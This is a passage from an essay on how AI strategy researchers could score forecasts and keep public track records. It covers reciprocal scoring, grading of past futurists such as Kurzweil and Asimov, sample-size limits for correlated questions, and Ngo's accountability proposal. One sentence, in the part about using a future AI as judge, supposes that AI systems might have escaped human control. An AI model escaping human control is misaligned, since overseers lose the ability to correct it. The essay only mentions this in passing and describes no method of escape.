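Another objection is that a single probability can hide how little someone knows. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* describes a die with a star on one side and three sides that nobody has seen, any of which might also have a star. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 but could be as high as 4/6. CSET argues that most uncertainty about AI risk is ignorance of this kind, and recommends methods that report both numbers. This is more honest than claiming to know that the chance is 30%, but a wide range is harder to test, since someone who says "between 17% and 67%" has ruled out very little. Forecasters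 could give a range to describe their evidence and still commit to one number for scoring.

### Claims that won't resolve in time

Some claims have no useful short-term implications. For these, forecasters can try to predict a judgment instead of an event.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* recommends *reciprocal scoring*, in which top forecasters predict each other's judgments. For example, two separate panels could estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100, and each forecaster would score better the closer they came to the other panel's median. If the panels can't communicate, the truth is a natural point for them to converge on, so forecasters have a reason to think carefully. They also get their scores immediately.

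But people can converge on a shared mistake under this method. Suppose a forecaster has good reason to think a risk is 20% but expects the other panel to say 2%. With a squared-error score, the forecaster expects a penalty of (0.20 − 0.02)², or 0.0324, for answering 20% and no penalty for answering 2%. The method therefore discourages people from using knowledge that others lack, even though a field needs that knowledge if its consensus is wrong. It would be more useful for measuring what careful people believe than for finding out whether they are right.

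Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting tools, has proposed having forecasters predict how a future AI will rate a strategy recommended today by a person or an AI. In ten years, or whenever an AI seems good enough, the most trusted AI evaluator would rate the strategy's strength. Forecasters would therefore have a reason to ask what a better-informed judge would think. Unlike most methods, this could in principle apply to advice and sign claims as well as to forecasts.

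People would have to agree on which AI to trust as the judge, and the company that builds it may have an interest in the verdict. An AI trained on today's writing could repeat today's fashionable opinions with more confidence. The method is also least reliable when it matters most, because if AI systems have escaped human control by then, their verdict on the strategies that were supposed to prevent this will be worthless. A wiser judge would not settle disagreements about values either, unless people specify whose values it should use. Researchers would still have to wait ten years to find out whether they had predicted the rating correctly.

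### What AI forecasters can do cheaply

Developing good questions takes a lot of work. The conditional trees project needed 24 interviews, then asked eight people for three probabilities on each of 75 questions, or about 1,800 judgments in total. McCaslin and colleagues call this labour the method's main limitation and suggest using language models to write or filter questions.

By 2026 developers had built systems that can read several research papers at once, turn their claims into forecasting questions and remove duplicates. Other AI systems criticise the questions and break them into parts, and the software combines several forecasts for each question. One system has processed research on subjects including cybersecurity, biosecurity, AI governance and the automation of AI research. A small macrostrategy group could use such a system to list a hundred implications of a new paper before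 publishing it, then ask people to check the ten that seem most informative.

Questions that are easy to produce aren't necessarily good, and these early uses don't show that AI forecasts are accurate enough to settle strategic disputes. Researchers could test the questions as McCaslin and colleagues did, by asking people on both sides how much each answer would change their minds. They could also score the forecasts on events a few months away. Few outcomes are available for scoring forecasts decades ahead, whether AI systems or people make them.

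AI could also help replace some of the records that people never made. If a model has seen nothing written after September 2023, researchers can ask it how likely Anthropic was to keep its promise for three years and score the answer immediately. A high probability would suggest that the reversal was hard to foresee from public information, while a low one would support people who say it was obvious all along. Researchers would have to check that no later information had leaked into the model's training, and one answer would prove little. But they could ask similar questions about hundreds of old strategic claims in an afternoon.

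## Would public track records make the work build on itself?

Public track records would probably help AI macrostrategy researchers build on each other's work, but only if the records included people's reasons and revisions as well as their scores. Scores alone mostly help readers decide whom to believe, and even that takes a large number of forecasts, because many forecasts about AI depend on the same few developments.

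### Records that already exist

Forecasting platforms keep the most systematic records. Metaculus scores forecasts when their questions resolve, and each user's profile shows their accuracy and calibration. The site also compares users with others who answered the same questions. But users choose what to forecast, and few of the questions are about strategy. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, mentions a 2021 analysis of forecasts on Metaculus and an older site, PredictionBook, including some for five or more years ahead. He found it hard to tell whether the forecasters had done well, or how much the questions resembled the ones he cared about.

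Staff at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) write down probabilities for what a grant will achieve and score them later. These forecasts are closer to strategy than benchmark scores, because staff make them when deciding where money should go. Still, a grantee can meet every milestone of a project that turns out to be useless. Karnofsky also notes that the grant investigators in the organisation's calibration report are not the people who researched when transformative AI would arrive, so the report is little help in judging their timeline estimates.

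Users of LessWrong, a forum where much of the macrostrategy debate takes place, look back at arguments as well as forecasts. Each year they nominate posts from the year before, review how well the posts have held up, and vote on them. A newcomer can then find a later judgment next to the original argument, which is closer to what a cumulative field needs. But the votes measure how much readers value a post, and they can value one that is wrong. A year or two is also too short to test most strategic claims.

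None of these records covers everything a well-known strategist has predicted over 20 years. To produce such a record, somebody has to search old texts, decide which sentences were predictions, and grade them, and each step has caused arguments.

### Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's misses

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, worried that people were adopting this view because of who held it. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he used six examples to argue that readers should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

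Garfinkel considered two of these predictions clear misses. In 1999, at about age 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and expected it to destroy humanity by default. In 2001, he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Three more examples depend on the reader's judgment. In the 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement writing an AI that would improve its own code without needing much computing power, but AI progress has since needed enormous amounts of it. Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky had greatly overstated the strength of his early case for AI risk and of a later argument from the mathematics of rational choice. Finally, as far as Garfinkel knew, Yudkowsky had not publicly taken this record into account.

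Garfinkel called his own examples cherry-picked and said a fuller survey would look better for Yudkowsky. In the discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he explained that while reading old papers and mailing lists, he had formed the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He wrote down the first examples that came to mind, then realised he couldn't show they were representative, so he dropped that claim.

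Such a list can show that Yudkowsky made some large mistakes, but not how often he was wrong or whether others did better. Garfinkel mentions in a footnote that Hanson had praised Cyc, an AI project that now looks like a dead end. A list of Hanson's worst predictions might be embarrassing too, and someone deciding whether to trust Yudkowsky or Hanson would need both lists.

Richard Ngo objected to the whole method. He wrote that anyone who explores a new subject will get things wrong and end up with a mixed track record, and that most people with cleaner records have never made a big claim. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but would still defer to the general direction of his views more than to almost anyone else's, because Yudkowsky had found important ideas before others did. Garfinkel replied that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best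 judge of how likely it is, and gave the example of the theory that covid leaked from a laboratory.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that the probabilities matter a great deal to a funder. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing a pandemic that would end humanity matters in only one possible future out of 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, it matters in more than half of them. (Shah had heard the higher figure secondhand and wasn't sure it was really Yudkowsky's view.)

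Ngo wanted to judge people by the policies they had recommended instead. Someone who gives nanotechnology a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and someone who gives it 90% will probably both recommend working on it, so the difference may not matter much. Shah agreed that past recommendations would be a better guide if people could evaluate them well, but thought that evaluating them was extremely hard. People state many more beliefs than policies, and others can check the beliefs. Ngo acknowledged that history happens only once, so it is hard to tell whether a policy was good or lucky.

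Garfinkel and Ngo therefore disagreed about how good Yudkowsky's track record was and about what a track record should measure. A complete list of his predictions would have corrected the cherry-picking, but it would not have settled how much credit he deserved for ideas that others later took up.

### Opposite verdicts on past futurists

Karnofsky wanted to know whether thoughtful people can predict technology decades ahead. He asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to grade the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their science fiction rather than for the accuracy of their predictions. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and rated how difficult each prediction was. The last column of the table recalculates Karnofsky's percentages with ambiguous predictions and near misses counted as wrong.

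| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous ones | Hit rate if they count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky called the overall record "fine". Asimov impressed him, having written in 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents on their phone screens and only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. Asimov also expected ground vehicles to hover. Heinlein did badly, especially on difficult predictions, getting one right and 16 wrong. Some of his correct predictions were very safe, such as that nobody would travel through time.

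The programmer Dan Luu reached the opposite conclusion in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). None of the well-known futurists he could score from Wikipedia's list was right more than 10% of the time. Patrick Dixon scored 10%, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. People who weren't known as futurists did better. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, got about half of his nine predictions right as written, and seven or eight if roughly correct ones count.

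Much of the gap between 45% and 7% probably comes from whose predictions Karnofsky and Luu chose to grade. Karnofsky graded predictions that novelists had made incidentally, while Luu graded people who had become famous for bold visions of the future. But both also discussed Kurzweil, and they disagreed about him.

Kurzweil has claimed that 86% of his predictions were right. Luu's figure of 7% comes from checking the list of predictions behind an article that repeated this claim. Volunteers separately graded 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2019, using a five-point scale from true to false. Karnofsky reported that verdicts of "false" or "weakly false" outnumbered "true" or "weakly true" by almost three to one. The two groups were about equal for an earlier set of predictions for 2009. Taking both sets into account, Karnofsky called Kurzweil's record something between "mediocre"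 and "fine".

Luu objected that any prediction that is not simply true is false as written. He also thought the total of all the volunteers' verdicts was meaningless, because many volunteers had skipped questions. The forum post *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* recalculated the results using several rules.

| Rule for counting a prediction as true | Predictions that pass | Share of 105 |
|---|---|---|
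| The most common grade is 1 | 14 | 13% |
| The average grade is below 2 | 8 | 8% |
| The median grade is 1 | 6 | 6% |
| The average grade is below 1.5 | 3 | 3% |

Kurzweil's accuracy therefore varies by a factor of more than four depending on the grading rule, even with the same predictions and the same volunteers. Under the strictest rule, a prediction can count as a failure because a few people misunderstood it. The most common grade for a prediction about cochlear implants was "true", but the average was about 2.5, apparently because volunteers interpreted "very effective" and "widely used" differently. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, the report on his 2009 predictions, argues more generally that charitable readers will accept a vague prediction that less charitable readers reject.

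Neither Karnofsky nor Luu compared the futurists' predictions with those of a simple rule, such as extending the trends of the time. Karnofsky says there is no clear benchmark and that people have to look at the predictions and judge how hard they were. Without a benchmark, a hit rate of 45% could be excellent or poor.

Most of the futurists also gave no probabilities. A 2002 paper judged about 45% of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, accurate. Luke Muehlhauser thought Kahn and Wiener had been 90–95% confident and called them grossly overconfident. Karnofsky was more impressed that they got so many interesting predictions right. If they gave each forecast a 90% chance, their Brier score would be 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would get by guessing 50% every time. If they gave each one 45%, their score would be about 0.25. Since nobody knows how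 confident Kahn and Wiener were, Muehlhauser and Karnofsky can agree on which forecasts were accurate and still disagree about how good the record is.

Language models could do such grading with less human labor. Arb's project took about eight person-weeks. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tried to repeat part of it with OpenAI's o1 model on an article by Asimov. The model found ten of the 14 predictions that Arb had found and gave seven of the ten the same grade. But Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the model's harsher grades closer to Arb's, so the agreement is not an independent check. Automated grading would be most useful for trying several rules on the same record, to see whether the verdict is the same under all of them.

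### How many forecasts would it take?

Clear questions and agreed grading rules would still leave the problem of luck. Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and one has a Brier score that is better by δ per question on average. The gap between their scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of σ. To have an 80% chance of detecting the advantage, with a test that wrongly finds a difference between equally good forecasters 5% of the time, they need about

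n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ/δ)²

independent questions. If σ is 0.2 and the advantage is 0.05, that is (2.8 × 4)², or about 125 questions. An advantage of 0.02 requires (2.8 × 10)², or 784. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 38 resolved questions after about three years. Under the same assumptions, 38 independent questions would be enough to detect only an advantage of 0.09 or more.

A leaderboard is even easier to misread, because someone always comes first. Suppose 20 equally good forecasters each answer 100 independent questions, and each person's score on a question varies around the group's average with a standard deviation of 0.2. Luck alone would put the leader's average score about 0.04 ahead of the group's.

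These numbers rest on the assumption that the result of one question gives no information about who will do better on the next. That is rarely true of questions about AI. If one forecaster expects rapid progress and another expects a slowdown, a few good years for AI will put the first ahead simultaneously on questions about benchmarks, company revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete. Karnofsky makes a similar point about Kurzweil, who will look broadly prescient if AI transforms the world this century and quite wrong if it doesn't.

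Correlation reduces the amount of information in a set of questions. If the gaps between two forecasters' scores on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then *n* questions are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 questions and a correlation of just 0.1, this is 100/10.9, or about 9. Adding more questions hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10. A language model that writes thousands of new questions about AI progress can't get past this limit if the questions all depend on the same trend.

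With about nine independent questions, the forecasters could reliably detect only an advantage of 0.18 or more. In the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters beat untrained people working alone by about 0.10 on the same scale in the middle weeks of a question. A hundred correlated questions about AI might therefore fail to distinguish a superforecaster from an ordinary volunteer.

Spreading the questions across unrelated subjects helps. If the 100 questions fall into ten groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group and none between groups, they provide about as much information as 53 independent questions. Forecasters can also make their predictions conditional on how fast AI progresses, for example by predicting what governments will do if AI automates most programming by 2029. A wrong guess about the speed of progress would then spoil fewer of their other forecasts. But some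 conditions will never occur, so forecasters would have to write more questions to get the same number of results.

Even with enough questions, researchers would learn only who forecasts well on subjects like these. The Persuasion Tournament suggested that this would not tell them whose views on extinction to trust.

### Easy questions, vague claims and status

People who know that others will score them may also change what they say, for example by answering easy questions to get a good record. Someone who correctly gives a 2% chance to each of 100 unlikely events can expect a Brier score of about 0.02 (lower is better), while someone who correctly gives 70% to each of 100 uncertain events can expect 0.21. Both are well calibrated, but the second has probably told readers much more that they didn't know.

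The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his resolved bets. According to Luu, he mostly bets against people who have made unrealistic claims, and he states the terms precisely. His bets are useful to readers because a claim he bets against is probably exaggerated. But his method won't predict a big change until the change is already very likely, so someone looking for new strategic ideas would learn little from copying it. He was also lucky at least once, when he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020 and Britain left a month after the deadline.

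Other people avoid being scored at all. Luu found that John Naisbitt, who wrote *Megatrends*, almost never said anything precise enough to be wrong. Luu also refused to grade predictions that something "may" happen, since they are true either way. Some futurists make many predictions and then mention only the successes. At a hit rate of 4%, 500 predictions produce 20 successes to advertise. A complete record prevents this, but only if someone else keeps it or the author can't delete anything.

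Senior researchers may have little reason to start a public track record. Audiences already treat success in research as a sign of good strategic judgment, though it is weak evidence. A famous researcher who starts a record could therefore lose a reputation for good judgment that they gained without having to predict anything. An unknown researcher has more to gain, but fewer people will look at their record.

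Critics can choose whose record to examine. In *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, Spicer's organisation, Sage, asked forum users whose AI predictions they would like it to grade. One commenter admitted being tempted to name Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of current AI, because they disagreed with him and expected him to look bad, and added that they wouldn't show cherry-picked results to a policymaker. Sage could reduce this bias by choosing names before looking at any predictions, as Karnofsky did when he picked the "Big Three" of science fiction.

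### Would scoring punish new ideas?

Ngo worries that records like the one Garfinkel compiled favour people who are quieter and say fewer useful things. They also favour people who report an average of everyone's opinions instead of their own. An average is often more accurate, but a field can't learn anything new if each member only repeats the average of the others. Original thinkers would lose influence, and everyone else would defer to people who were also deferring to others.

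This is a serious problem for records that count hits. A researcher who suggests ten unlikely but important possibilities, and is right about one, has a hit rate of 10%. With a Brier score, the penalty is much smaller. If the researcher gave each possibility a 10% chance, the score is 0.09, and the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Researchers can suggest strange ideas without damaging a record scored this way, as long as they don't claim that the ideas are probably true.

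The Brier score still does not reward forecasters for thinking of the possibility. A public record could also credit people whose arguments led others to change a forecast, much as the Persuasion Tournament rewarded useful explanations. Forecasters could give two probabilities, one based on their own reasoning and one that takes other people's views into account. Researchers could use the first to find out who had noticed something others had missed, and readers would use the second to make decisions.

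### Ngo's accountability without a judge

In *What just happened?*, Ngo proposes holding AI safety researchers accountable without scores. He wants individuals to demand honest public conversations about what happened and what should have happened, and to decide whom to fund, work for and associate with partly by how willing people are to have these conversations and how sincere they seem. He rejects "any centralized judgement process" because he thinks no existing institution is reliable enough to run one.

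Ngo asks people who make complicated strategic decisions to state their cruxes, the beliefs on which those decisions depend. He wants them to admit when events disprove one of these beliefs, and to announce when a decision comes to rest on a different one. He prefers that individuals do this in their own names, because no particular person is accountable for a group statement. For example, Ngo believes that Dario Amodei originally intended Anthropic not to advance AI capabilities. He argues that if Amodei had said so publicly, Anthropic's employees and other safety researchers could have responded more easily when the company began advancing them.

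This proposal covers decisions as well as forecasts, so it includes advice, which a Brier score leaves out. It also needs no threshold or deadline. Ngo's essay contains a small example of what he asks for. He had criticised Amodei for publishing an influential paper on how AI improves with scale, but withdrew the criticism because of new evidence and left the original sentence visible.

The weakness is that each reader judges sincerity for themselves. Ngo gives Paul Christiano some credit for writing a retrospective on his work at OpenAI, but finds it too defensive. Another reader could find it fair. People will probably be more generous to their friends and more careful with anyone who might fund them, and these are the habits Ngo wants to change.

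Ngo praises Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and then warned the public about AI. Jan Kulveit replied that people listened to Kokotajlo largely because he had worked there, and that someone with enough foresight never to join would have trouble getting noticed. Written cruxes could help a little. A researcher who turns down a job at an AI company could publish the reason and predict what the company will do, so that others can later see who was right.

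### What later researchers would need

Researchers can learn from a score that somebody was wrong, but they also need to know which part of the reasoning to keep. Patrick Dixon, the best of Luu's futurists, correctly predicted that software would still have bugs, but he thought this was because programmers would be too busy rewriting old programs for new chips. According to Luu, almost no bugs have that cause. Someone who saw only the successful prediction might trust the explanation and use it again.

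Recording revisions is just as important. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years human life expectancy would be growing by more than a year every year. By 2016 he expected this in 2029, so his predicted date had moved 18 years later in 15 years, and Luu complains that he kept using the same method. A record with only the latest forecast would hide the change in date, and one with only the failed forecast wouldn't show whether he had learned from it.

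Admitting that old work was wrong isn't enough either. Yudkowsky has disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. But as Garfinkel remembers it, Yudkowsky's account of that period explained why he was slow to see the danger of AI, rather than why he had been so confident about dates. Readers of a blanket disavowal know not to rely on the old conclusions, but they can't tell whether the same way of thinking also produced the new ones.

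| What the record contains | How a later researcher could use it |
|---|---|
| The claim, its date and a probability | Score it when the outcome is known |
| The main reasons for it | See which reason failed, or whether the claim was right by luck |
| Each version of the model or argument | Put in better numbers without starting again |
| An explanation of each miss | Check whether the same mistake affects other claims |
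| The revision, and any advice that depended on the old claim | Find out what else has to change |

The AI Futures Project has come closest to keeping a record like this. It published its timeline model and explained each correction, so other researchers could build on the model years before anyone could score its main forecast.

Luu thinks people who predict well also examine their own failures closely. His examples are Yegge, who graded himself more harshly than Luu had, and Microsoft executives in the 1990s, who wrote to each other about why earlier projects had failed. These examples are suggestive, but Luu picked them from memory because he already thought their predictions were good, and he admits this could bias the comparison. Someone could test the idea by asking a random half of a group of forecasters to write an explanation and a revision after each miss, then checking whether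 their later forecasts improve and whether other people reuse their work more often.
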